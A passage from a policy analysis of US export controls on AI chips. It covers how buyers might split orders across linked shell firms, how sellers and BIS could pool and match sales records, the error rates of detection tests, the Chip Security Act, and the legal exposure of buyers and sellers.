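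BIS wrote these red flags to find chips heading for forbidden users. To find several buyers acting as one, a seller would have to compare its customers with each other.

| What two buyers share | Why it might connect them | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A registered address | One person may run both from the same office | A company-services firm may give hundreds of clients the same address |
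| A director | The same person may be taking both sets of decisions | Singapore companies need a locally resident director, and some people do this for many clients |
| A bank account or payer | Whoever pays for both orders probably wants both | A leasing company may finance unrelated customers |
| A delivery site | The chips may end up in one cluster | Many companies rent space in the same data centre |
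| A recent founding date | Someone may have created both for this purchase | Start-ups are new, and many want AI chips |

The payer's identity is probably the most useful of these, as it was in several of the smuggling cases. It can also point to someone who controls a buyer without owning it, like the lender in the earlier example.

A shared address is weaker evidence that buyers are connected, and it wouldn't by itself have brought a company under the Affiliates Rule. But in 2024 BIS began adding some addresses to the Entity List without naming a company, and according to Kharon, BIS advises extra care with businesses at high-risk addresses.

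Checks are more reliable when they combine several signs. Two buyers that share an address may be unrelated, but two that were formed in the same week and share a director and a payer are very likely related. Banks make a similar judgement when they use shared staff and accounts to decide whether to count several firms' cash deposits together.

A buyer can defeat most of these comparisons by having each of its companies buy from a different seller. Each seller can still see that its customer is new, or that somebody else pays the customer's bills. Software that compared all the sellers' records could find the other signs, if the sellers collected the same details and agreed to pool them.

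### Do straw owners make the checks pointless?

Suppose a buyer recruits five acquaintances, and each registers a company and becomes its sole shareholder. Their passports and certificates of incorporation are genuine. A seller that checks who owns one of the companies finds a real person who isn't on any list, and finds no link to the other four companies. On this view, ownership checks mostly catch honest corporate groups, which never hid their subsidiaries, and a determined buyer can get past the checks by recruiting a few people.

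The objection is right about what a register can show, but relying on straw owners is riskier for chips than for cold medicine. An acquaintance who legally owns a company with $51 million of H100s could refuse to hand them over, or could sell them. The real buyer will want protection, such as a signed agreement, a power of attorney or a loan secured on the chips, and investigators can later find these as evidence. Using relatives or employees instead reduces the risk of theft but makes the connection easier to trace.

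Asking about ownership can also create an offence where there might not have been one. A company that orders 1,700 chips without saying who owns it has said nothing false. If the seller first requires it to certify who controls it, who is paying and who will use the chips, a straw owner has to refuse, tell the truth or lie. Lying to obtain an export is a crime under US export law, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, which may be easier than proving why somebody divided an order.

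If the certificate requires only the names of registered shareholders, the straw owner can answer truthfully without revealing who is behind the purchase. Requiring the names of anyone who can direct the company, has lent it the money or has a right to its chips would cover the nominee and the lender in the earlier examples. But honest buyers would have more to fill in, and a company with an ordinary bank loan might not know whether to mention it.

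The smuggling cases, most of which involved lies about the user, suggest that the threat of prosecution has limits as a deterrent. People already risking prison for smuggling may be willing to make another false statement. A straw owner with no other part in the scheme might be deterred, particularly if they live in the United States or a country that would extradite them. The threat is much weaker for someone in a country that wouldn't extradite them.

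Some buyers could combine their chips without anyone lying about who owns them. Five independent cloud companies, each with its own shareholders and money, could each buy 1,700 H100s and rent all of them to the same customer on five-year contracts. All five could answer every ownership question truthfully, and the customer would still have the use of 8,500 chips. Finding this out would require asking who was renting the chips.

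## How could sales by different sellers be added up, and how often would the result be wrong?

BIS could add up purchases from different sellers if all of them reported their sales to one database. To find a split purchase, it would also have to work out which buyers belonged together, and it would sometimes get that wrong. In the example below, a test that catches 90% of splitters still flags about two honest buyers for every splitter it catches.

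### Five firms and three sellers

Suppose the limit is 1,700 chips and five firms with the same hidden owner buy 600 each. Two buy from seller 1, two from seller 2 and one from seller 3.

| | Total per firm | Total per owner |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller's own records | 600 | 1,200 at seller 1, 1,200 at seller 2, 600 at seller 3 |
| All sellers' records combined | 600 | 3,000 |

Only the last total is over the limit. If seller 1 learns that its two customers have the same owner, it still counts only 1,200 chips and could sell them another 500. If BIS combines all the sales but doesn't know about the owner, it sees five companies, each of which has used about a third of its allowance.

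BIS needs to connect only three of the five firms, because any three bought 1,800 chips between them. If an analyst has a 50% chance of tracing each firm to the owner, the chance of tracing at least three is also 50%. It rises to 84% if the chance for each firm is 70%, and falls to 16% if it is 30%.

The owner can make detection less likely by using ten firms that buy 300 chips each, since the analyst must then trace at least six of them. If the analyst has a 50% chance of tracing each firm, the chance of tracing at least six is 38%. At 30% per firm, it is 5%. These figures assume that tracing one firm doesn't help the analyst trace the others, but in practice a single bank transfer or an accountant who talks might expose all ten.

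### Four ways to pool the sales

In the simplest design, every seller would report to BIS, which would see all the buyers and quantities, while the sellers would learn nothing about each other. BIS could stop a shipment only if sellers had to report it first and wait for an answer. (Under LPP, sellers would have emailed BIS in advance only about large shipments, with no set waiting period.) If sellers had to wait and BIS knew who owned the five firms, it could stop the third order, which takes them over the limit. If sellers reported monthly instead, all five orders might arrive before anyone added them up.

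Alternatively, each chip maker could add up its distributors' sales. NVIDIA decides who gets its scarcest chips, so it could refuse to supply a distributor before any chips shipped. But it would see only sales of its own products, and a buyer that had used up its allowance on NVIDIA chips could get a second allowance by buying from AMD. The maker would also have to turn away a paying customer on suspicion.

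A neutral body could instead run a stop-sale system. NPLEx, the US system for cold medicine, enforced each person's limit well but couldn't tell who was buying for the same drug maker. For chips, a sale might go like this:

1. The seller enters the buyer's company number, its declared owner and the number of chips.
2. The system adds the order to earlier purchases by that buyer and any firms linked to it.
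3. If the total is within the limit, the system reserves the chips against the buyer's allowance. If not, it tells the seller to apply for a licence.
4. The seller confirms the shipment or cancels it, and a cancellation releases the reservation.

The reservation matters because chips can take months to arrive. Without it, five sellers could check the same unused allowance on the same day and each get approval. The body would also have to stop sellers from using queries to work out how much a customer had bought from other sellers, which they could do by asking about 100 chips, then 500, then 1,000. Requiring a signed order with each query would make that harder.

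A post titled *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes a neutral body that would track AI chips, though for a different purpose. It builds on work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who argued that regulators would need a directory of chip owners to be confident that AI developers were reporting all their training runs. Such a directory could also show who held too many chips, if it recorded the real owners.

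The last design lets sellers compare customers without showing each other their lists. Seller 1 encrypts its customers' company numbers with a secret key and sends them to seller 2, which encrypts them again with its own key. Seller 2 does the same with its list, which seller 1 then encrypts again. With a suitable form of encryption, the order of the two keys doesn't matter, so a customer on both lists produces the same final code. The sellers learn only which customers they share. More elaborate versions can also add up the quantities.

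This works best for a company that buys under one name from several sellers. The five firms have different company numbers, so their purchases would not be matched. The sellers could also compare directors' names or bank accounts in encrypted form, but encryption turns "Tan Wei Ming" and "Wei Ming Tan" into unrelated codes, so a change in word order or a small difference in spelling would hide the link.

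| Design | Who sees names and quantities | Can it stop a shipment? | Sales it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to BIS | BIS | Only if sellers must wait for an answer | Those by firms with no duty to report |
| Chip maker's records | The maker, for its own chips | Yes, by refusing supply | Other makers' chips and most resales |
| Neutral stop-sale system | The neutral body | Yes | Those by firms outside the system |
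| Encrypted lists | No one sees a full list | Yes, if sellers compare before shipping | Those by sellers that don't take part, and those to linked firms with no matching details |

Second-hand chips are a problem for all four. A cloud company that sells 600 used H100s may never have dealt with BIS or a chip maker, and may not know it has anything to report. Rentals are even harder to track because the chips aren't sold again. A sales record would also miss chips that buyers already owned when it began, unless somebody took an inventory.

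### What records already exist?

Exporters usually have to file an electronic declaration when they ship chips from the United States. It lists the foreign consignee, quantity, value and ECCN, so BIS can already total what one consignee has received from several US exporters. But the declaration doesn't include the consignee's owner, and the total leaves out domestic sales, shipments from foreign factories and falsely declared chips.

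Licence records are more useful where every chip needs a licence, which is now the case for most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Exporters must give BIS the buyer's name and the quantity when they apply, before anything ships, and BIS can compare applications from different exporters. But the records show the quantity BIS approved, which may be more than the exporter eventually sent.

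Serial numbers could prevent double counting. If a distributor buys 600 chips and resells them to a cloud company, adding up both sales gives 1,200 chips. With serial numbers, BIS could see that the same 600 chips were resold and count them only against the current owner. But BIS would have to rely on whoever reads the numbers. According to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used false serial numbers to avoid detection.

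NVIDIA probably has the best commercial records. It now requires *neoclouds*, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates them any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a report in The Information. NVIDIA declined to comment and hasn't published the requirement. If the report is right, NVIDIA might notice a Beijing company renting 700 chips from each of five operators. BIS's limit on rented computing power doesn't add up rentals from different operators.

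On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA also said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The neoclouds must use it to show where their chips are, and a new compliance chief will report to NVIDIA's chief executive and board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software estimates location from data the servers send and from how long their signals take to arrive. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is fewer than the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone.

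Location data could help link buyers, though it doesn't show who bought a chip. If 3,000 chips sold to five firms were all in one building, that would be a good reason to ask whether the firms were related. But the location software works only if the buyer installs it, and a shell firm that never calls itself a neocloud might not be asked to.

### Proposals for a chip registry

In October 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, asked BIS to create a registry of large clusters of advanced chips in the United States, to track those that companies might use to train powerful models. Such a registry counts chips by location instead of by buyer, so hiding the owner doesn't affect the total. It would count the five firms' chips together if they all went into one American data centre, but only once they were there, and it would not cover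 them if they went to Malaysia.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for reporting sales, including draft text for a new section of the EAR. The owner of the chips would report to BIS when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location over any three months, if a foreign company or place was involved. The report would list each item's serial number, its new owner, and the owner or operator of its new location, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. The draft is based on an existing requirement for thermal cameras, and Grunewald and Fist believe BIS could adopt it without new powers or money.

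The previous owner would have to report each transfer, so a reseller would have the same duty as a manufacturer. This would close one of the gaps in manufacturers' own records. The draft also counts a move between two buildings of the same company as a change of location, so five firms that gathered their chips in one foreign data centre after buying them would have to report any move that was large enough.

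Whether the five sales were large enough to require reports depends on what counts as an item. The draft uses the control-list entry for computers and similar equipment containing AI chips. An eight-chip server might count as one item, so a firm buying 600 chips would receive only 75 items. The draft also doesn't say whether to count the items sent to each buyer or everything the seller transferred. If the count is per buyer, none of the five sales would need a report. If it covers everything the seller transferred, seller 1 and seller 2 would each have to report 150 items, while seller 3 would be exempt unless it had other customers. BIS would then have reports covering 2,400 of the 3,000 chips, which is enough to exceed the limit.

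Small smugglers could also stay below the reporting threshold. In their model of smuggling, Grunewald and Fist assumed that a typical Chinese vendor supplied through shell companies might sell as few as 17 chips a month, or 51 in three months. Even a vendor at the top of their range, selling 1,000 a month, could spread its purchases over many firms. Adding up reports can't reveal sales that nobody has to report, so the reporting threshold needs to be far lower than the limit it supports.

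Reports could also arrive too late. A seller would have until the end of the following month to report, so BIS might not hear about a sale on 1 March until 30 April. Temporary loans and leases don't count as a change of ownership. The draft would give investigators a good history of where chips went, but it wouldn't stop the sale that took a buyer over the limit.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon give the Commerce Department the power to keep such a record through the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then set out to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

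The version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill in June, mainly concerns *chip security mechanisms*. These are ways of checking that exported chips haven't gone to a forbidden country, such as inspections, written assurances from trusted companies and software that estimates location. Commerce would have a year from enactment to issue a final rule requiring them.

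A less prominent part of the amendment deals with records. It says that Commerce "may":

- verify who owns an exported chip and where it is
- keep a record of the location and current end user of each chip
- require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing exported chips to supply the information for that record

With those powers, BIS could collect records of sales by NVIDIA, server makers and resellers in one place. The amendment doesn't require this, and it sets no quantity limit to compare the totals with. The records would list end users, so BIS would still have to find out which of them shared an owner. For example, each of the five firms could appear as the end user of its own 600 chips.

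The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, so the record could miss domestic sales such as Lenovo's to Hao Global. FDD wants Congress to go further and limit Chinese companies' access to American AI chips wherever those companies are, including in the United States.

Collecting the data shouldn't cost sellers much. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected companies to have the required information readily available, and put their costs below $214 million a year, the threshold at which it must warn Congress of a burden on business. It estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, costing a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Both estimates cover the whole act, in the committee's version. Ten people could maintain a database, but they would also have to write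 regulations and process licences, leaving little time to trace the owners of thousands of buyers.

In July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to include the act in their version of the defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, then endorsed the act and related chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and expected the text of the defence bill within days. That text could still change the record-keeping powers.

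The two companion bills that Scott approved wouldn't add up purchases. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines. A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A reward might do more than a database to expose five straw owners, since each of them knows they are acting for someone else and no seller has recorded that.

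### How would an analyst connect the five firms?

Suppose BIS has a full list of sales to 10,000 buyers. An analyst looking for split purchases would go through four steps.

Adding up sales by different sellers requires *entity matching*, which means deciding whether records under different names refer to the same person or group. The same company may appear as "Sunrise Cloud Sdn Bhd" in one seller's records and "SUNRISE CLOUD (M) SDN. BHD." in another's. Software strips out punctuation and legal endings, then scores how similar the names, addresses and phone numbers are. A company registration number is better evidence than any of these, if sellers collect it. Chinese names are especially hard to match because the same surname can be spelled Chen, Chan or Tan, depending on where the person grew up.

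To link different companies, the analyst then looks for details they share, such as a director or the bank account that paid for the chips. Even an accurate test can produce many false links because there are so many pairs to compare. With 10,000 buyers there are almost 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in 100,000 would create about 500 false links.

False links can also form chains. For example, firm A might share a director with firm B, B an address with C, and C a lender with D. Software that treats every link as proof of a connection would put all four in one group, although A and D have nothing in common. The analyst can reduce these errors by ignoring addresses that hundreds of companies use and by requiring at least two shared details before linking a pair, but a stricter test would also miss more real groups.

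For every group, the analyst adds up the chips its members received during the counting window. If the software has linked at least three of the five firms, the linked firms' total is over 1,700. This step finds purchases over the limit whether or not anyone meant to evade it.

An analyst can look for an unusual number of orders just below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,700 chips and buyers usually place about 20 orders in each range of 100 chips, such as 1,400 to 1,499, but 60 orders fall between 1,600 and 1,699. About 40 of those buyers have probably adjusted their orders because of the limit. The analyst can't tell which 40, and some may have dropped a few chips they didn't need instead of splitting a purchase. An honest buyer with a large budget might also order 212 eight-chip servers, or 1,696 chips, because that is the most that fits under the limit.

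This last test would not flag the five firms, because 600 is far below 1,700. Clustering is better at showing that a limit distorts the market than at finding a buyer who splits orders carefully. The analyst would do better to look for several new companies that placed orders of the same size within a few weeks.

### What has worked on payments?

For years, banks and researchers have used software to try to detect smurfing. The software treats accounts as points in a network and payments as lines between them. A typical sign is money that leaves one account, passes through many others in small amounts and comes together again.

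In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019), Mark Weber and colleagues tested several methods for finding illicit transactions, using data on about 204,000 real Bitcoin transactions. A company that traces cryptocurrency had labelled less than a quarter of these as lawful or illicit, and the test left out the rest. The best method caught about two thirds of the illicit transactions in the test, and about 96% of the transactions it flagged were illicit. But roughly a tenth of the labelled transactions were illicit, which made them much easier to find than they would be in the network as a whole. Every method also did badly after a large illegal market shut down and its users changed their habits.

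Banks rarely release customer records, so many researchers use invented data. In *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023), Erik Altman and colleagues simulated an economy in which some people launder money in known patterns, including the one just described. Every illicit transaction in the simulation is labeled, whereas a real bank's records treat undetected laundering as legitimate. About one transaction in 1,000 was illicit in one version, and about one in 2,000 in another. One of the strongest methods scored more than 60% on the first version and less than 30% on the second, using a measure that combines the share of laundering caught with the share of flags that were right.

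A simulation contains only the tricks that its designers thought of. Software can do well in the simulation by learning how it works, then fail to catch real criminals, who also change their methods when they get caught. The problem is worse for chips because there are no known cases of anyone splitting an order to stay under a limit, so anyone training software to find such orders would have to invent every example. With only thousands of buyers to check, BIS would probably do better with simple rules that an official can explain and a buyer can dispute.

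### How often would a flag be wrong?

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 buyers are splitting purchases. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags

90 + 2% of 9,900 = 90 + 198 = 288 buyers,

of whom 90 are guilty. A flag is therefore right only 31% of the time, although the test sounds accurate. The reason is that honest buyers are so much more common that even a small share of them outnumbers the splitters. If only ten buyers were splitting, the test would catch nine and wrongly flag about 200, so just 4% of its flags would be right. Nobody knows which figure is closer.

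Testing whole groups instead of single companies can lower the share of flags that are correct, even though groups do the splitting. This happens when splitters make up a smaller share of groups than of companies. Suppose the 100 splitters form 20 groups of five, and the other buyers form 7,980 groups, most of them a single company. At the same error rates, the test catches 18 of the 20 splitting groups and wrongly flags about 160 others, so only 10% of the flags are right.

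Testing groups helps only if it produces fewer mistakes. It could do so because a group provides more evidence than one company, and a single small buyer can't exceed the limit, whoever owns it. For the share of correct flags to match the original 31%, the test could flag no more than about 0.5% of honest groups. If it flagged 0.2% of them, just over half the flags would be right.

BIS could also test only large orders. Suppose 1,000 buyers, including 80 of the splitters, order at least 500 chips each. The test then catches 72 splitters and wrongly flags about 18 honest buyers.

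| What BIS tests | Splitters caught | Honest ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 buyers | 90 of 100 | 198 | 31% |
| 8,000 groups, with 2% false flags | 18 of 20 groups | 160 groups | 10% |
| 8,000 groups, with 0.2% false flags | 18 of 20 groups | 16 groups | 53% |
| 1,000 buyers of at least 500 chips | 72 of 100 | 18 | 80% |

Large orders look like the best place to start, but the test would now miss 28 splitters instead of ten. The test would also become less useful once buyers learned about it. For example, the owner of the five firms could set up two more and have each of the seven order fewer than 500 chips.

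Checking the flagged buyers a second time loses fewer splitters. BIS could ask all 288 to say who paid for their chips. If this check also catches 90% of splitters and wrongly suspects 5% of honest buyers, it leaves 81 splitters and about ten honest buyers, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and it adds nothing if both rely on the same shared address.

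Staff have to check the flagged buyers, often abroad. Grunewald and Fist reported that BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia. If half of the 288 flagged buyers were in that region, each officer would have 24 to investigate on top of existing work.

A stop-sale system avoids most of these errors when one company exceeds the limit under its own name, because the system only has to add up that company's purchases and can safely block the sale. If companies are only suspected of being linked, it would make sense to send the case to an official before anyone refuses an order.

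### Confidentiality and competition law

Sellers have good reasons not to want their sales in a shared record. A rival who could see which chips each buyer bought, and when, would know whom to approach and roughly what those buyers were planning. Foreign spies and thieves would also want the record. But BIS already holds similar information in licence applications, and Huizenga's amendment would apply the existing confidentiality rules of US export law to the new record. It would also require Commerce to consult on how companies should share the information securely, and to allow for countries whose privacy laws keep data at home. None of this would prevent a theft, but BIS could limit the damage by collecting only what it needs to add up purchases, which doesn't include prices.

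Sharing sales records could also cause problems under competition law. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and companies that exchange current sales figures for named customers may find it easier to fix prices or divide the market. Jointly refusing to supply a customer could also be illegal. Banks that share suspicions about money laundering have a specific legal protection, but chip sellers have no obvious equivalent.

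The risk is lowest if each seller is legally required to report to BIS and learns nothing in return, because the sellers then make no agreement and exchange no information. A neutral body that answers only yes or no is nearly as safe, provided that a regulation sets the limit and sellers can't use the answers to work out a rival's sales. Comparing encrypted lists shows competitors which customers they share, so sellers would probably want an official assurance first.

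Records kept by a chip maker are the hardest to defend. Faisal observes that while chips are scarce, NVIDIA's allocation decisions determine which neoclouds grow. A neocloud that hands over its customer list must trust NVIDIA not to favour a competitor or approach those customers itself. NVIDIA can truthfully answer that it needs to know the users to obey the export rules, but BIS could collect the same list and has no commercial interest in the customers.

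Some critics also fear that tracking chips would mean building in spyware or a remote off switch. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, replies that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The June amendment states only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which is weaker than a ban. A sales record wouldn't need either feature, since sellers can report a serial number without changing the chip.

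## When should dividing an order be an offence, and what would the rules cost honest buyers?

Under US export law, prosecutors can already seek up to 20 years in prison for a buyer who divides an order to evade a licence requirement. The law is less helpful to buyers who divide orders for ordinary reasons and want to know in advance whether that is allowed. Delay and uncertainty would probably hurt these buyers more than paperwork would.

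### Counting divided orders and punishing them

A counting rule adds orders together whatever the reason for them, while an offence punishes someone for dividing an order to avoid a duty. If five firms with the same hidden owner each bought 600 chips, BIS could apply a limit of 1,700 per owner only by showing who owned the firms and how many chips they received. To prove an offence, it would also have to show that the owner knew about the limit and divided the order among the firms to avoid it.

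A court that wrongly infers a motive may send an honest person to prison. That is also a more serious mistake than BIS wrongly adding two buyers' orders together, which makes an honest company wait for a licence it didn't need.

A regime may still want both an offence and a counting rule. With an offence alone, a conglomerate could collect 3,000 chips through subsidiaries that never coordinated their purchases, and those chips would make the same cluster whatever the owner intended. A counting rule alone would miss a buyer who takes one yearly allowance in December and another in January, or who rents 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators. An offence could cover both cases if the buyer chose those dates or operators to avoid a licence.

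The offence should probably apply only to buyers who get, or try to get, more than the limit in total. A hospital group that wants 1,800 chips and settles for 1,700 to avoid the wait has changed its order because of the limit, but it has also complied with the limit. LVS, the exception for low-value shipments, has a clause against adjusting orders that doesn't make this distinction.

### What the regulations forbid

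Outside LVS, BIS would have to rely on general provisions. BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, contains several that could apply.

| Provision | What it forbids | Possible use against splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Any action taken with intent to evade the rules | An owner orders through five firms to avoid a licence |
| Misrepresentation | False statements or hidden facts in connection with an export | A shell firm certifies that it has no parent |
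| Aiding or causing | Helping, advising or inducing someone to break the rules | An accountant sets up the five firms for this purpose |
| Solicitation | Asking someone to break the rules | A seller suggests the split |
| Acting with knowledge | Selling, storing, using or servicing goods despite knowing of a violation | A data centre hosts the chips after learning how the buyer got them |

The evasion provision is broad, but buyers can still dispute whether it covers split orders. If a rule gives each company its own allowance, a buyer with five companies can argue that it followed the rule as written. BIS can answer that the provision covers any action taken with intent to evade. A specific ban on structuring would settle the dispute, but LPP, the repealed exemption for AI chips, didn't have one.

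For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "willfully". Congress dropped that requirement for cash structuring after *Ratzlaf* but kept it in export law, so prosecutors would probably have to show that the buyer knew splitting was illegal. The maximum fine is $1 million.

Civil penalties can be much larger. By law, BIS can fine a violator up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, according to a BIS rule reposted by the eRulemaking Program. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $364,992 by September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). For one order of 600 H100s at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $36 million, twice the order's value.

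BIS sometimes fines companies twice the value of the goods they shipped. In February 2026, it fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

### A buyer who splits, a seller who suggests it and a seller who doesn't ask

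The best evidence that a buyer split an order knowingly would be the buyer's own messages. In the case of the two Thai companies, Gerut reports that one defendant allegedly told another "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" in a draft sales pitch. Without a message like that, prosecutors would need a sequence of events that suggests intent, such as an owner asking about a licence, hearing that it will take months and registering five companies the following week.

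A sales manager who tells a customer to split an order among its subsidiaries so that nobody has to apply for a licence may be guilty of solicitation, even if the customer refuses. If the customer agrees, both may be guilty of conspiracy. But the same advice would be lawful under a rule that deliberately gave each subsidiary its own allowance. A seller can also safely tell a customer that the customer has 400 chips left in its allowance and needs a licence for the rest of the order.

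The seller who notices signs of splitting and says nothing is the hardest of the three to judge. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer it when someone consciously disregards known facts or avoids learning others. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* warned that ignoring a red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case, though it was discussing chips used to train Chinese AI models.

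A distributor that receives five orders for 600 chips in a week, all paid from the same account, has good reason to ask who owns the buyers. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, advise exporters to ask themselves what they think is really happening. They say that a red flag doesn't rule out a sale, but that the exporter should first establish that nobody is evading the rules.

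BIS hasn't said what percentage counts as a high probability. In the earlier example, only 31% of the flags were right, so such a flag shouldn't by itself amount to knowledge, though it would be a reason to ask questions.

Export Law Blog points out that the EAR also doesn't specify whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Two sales representatives might each handle one of the linked buyers and never speak.

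Five distributors with one order each would have no such warning. They could still face civil penalties, because BIS doesn't generally have to prove knowledge to penalise a sale made without a required licence. The distributor whose sale took the group over the limit would be liable, even if it had done the same checks as the other four.

### Cases about staying under a limit

The closest export cases involve sellers and buyers who kept a price or value under a limit. In one, BIS accused Teledyne FLIR, a thermal camera maker, of evasion over a 2018 project with a Chinese drone manufacturer. A foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. BIS alleged that the company set its prices to keep that share below the threshold, according to *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*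 (2026).

BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* alleges 19 violations, and the pricing was only part of the case. But the pricing part suggests that BIS would treat arranging a transaction to fit under a threshold as evasion, even outside LVS. BIS could naturally extend that approach to divided chip orders.

A 2016 indictment may involve splitting, but prosecutors didn't charge splitting itself. They accused Amin Yu, who bought equipment for a Chinese university, of failing to file the electronic declarations that exporters usually need for goods worth more than $2,500. A reader of Export Law Blog's *Woman Indicted for Failure to File Electronic Export Information Forms* (2016) noticed that she had listed three items with the same description at $2,499.99 each, and guessed that she had split them to avoid the declaration. The blogger thought she might have listed low values to reduce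 Chinese import duties.

Undervaluing goods to avoid the same declaration has led to convictions, but a false value is easier to prove than a motive for dividing an order. The charity NuDay did this with aid for Syria, according to Mondaq's *Syrian Aid Charity Sentenced for Export Violations*, although exports to Syria needed a declaration whatever their value. In the Justice Department's *West Virginia Man Pleads Guilty to Export Fraud Violation*, a Commerce Department agent says that undervaluing shipments to avoid reporting violates the export rules.

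### Reaching shell firms abroad

BIS can fine a Malaysian shell firm, but it may never collect the money, because the firm may have no assets once it has passed on the chips.

Cutting the firm off from American goods is easier. In May 2025, BIS said it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for supporting certain AI training even if they hadn't broken the EAR, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. BIS can also issue a *denial order*, which can bar someone from sending or receiving any goods covered by the EAR and forbid others to supply that person.

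Neither measure does much to a firm that only planned to place one order, and its owner can register another firm for a few thousand dollars. BIS would do better to target the owner, the company that paid or the data centre using the chips. A data centre has more to lose because it needs spare parts and will probably want newer chips in a few years.

The knowledge provision also covers storing and servicing, so anyone who later learns that chips came from a split purchase can violate it by storing or servicing them. A manufacturer that discovers the scheme, for example, can't lawfully repair the chips. Gerut quotes NVIDIA as saying that it doesn't provide service or support for diverted systems.

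The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put pressure on governments. In its November 2026 rule, it said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. Some of the burden would fall on honest buyers in those countries.

### How many people does BIS have for this?

The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Gerut reports that this would double the export control workforce, implying that it had about 540 positions when she wrote in May 2026. Congress had already approved an extra $44 million for enforcement and other work, and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland.

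Those 540 people also handle machine tools, chemicals, aircraft parts and everything else on the control list. A lawyer told Gerut that most export investigations take years. By the time BIS proved why somebody had divided an order, the chips might be close to obsolete. A counting rule that stopped the third of five orders would avoid that wait, if BIS knew the firms were connected.

### Honest purchases that look split

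Brazil has about 70 federal universities. If BIS had treated the federal government as their ultimate parent under LPP, they would have shared one allowance of 1,700 H100s, or about 24 each. BIS probably didn't intend this reading, but a cautious seller might not have assumed so.

Departments within one university have a smaller version of the problem. They would rarely need 1,700 chips between them, but someone would have to certify the total for the whole university, and the physics department may not know what the medical school has bought. BIS bans false statements even when they aren't deliberate. It also treats a certificate as continuing in effect, so the person who signed it must report any material change.

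Corporate groups can be just as loosely connected. An investment fund might own four data-centre companies that each buy 500 chips, for a total of 2,000. If the companies compete, they have good reason not to tell one another what they are buying. The fund could keep the count itself, but it would have to ask every company about its purchases before any of them placed an order.

A reseller that buys 2,000 chips for 40 universities would appear in a chip maker's records as one large buyer. If it took delivery in batches of 200, it might look like it was trying to avoid notice. BIS could solve this by counting the chips toward the universities' limits, as long as the reseller reported who the universities were.

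A cloud company that expands in stages, like the one that buys 900 chips in March and 900 in October, hasn't split an order. If it was waiting for a new power connection, a construction schedule written before March would be good evidence of that.

For buyers like these, waiting for a licence would cost far more than the extra 25 minutes of paperwork. If a company could have rented out 600 H100s at $2 an hour each, every 30 days of delay would cost it up to

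600 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $864,000

in revenue. If the test in the earlier example delayed 198 honest buyers with orders that size for a month, they would lose about $171 million between them. Most would have smaller orders, and some could use other chips in the meantime, so the real loss would probably be lower.

### Safe harbours and appeals

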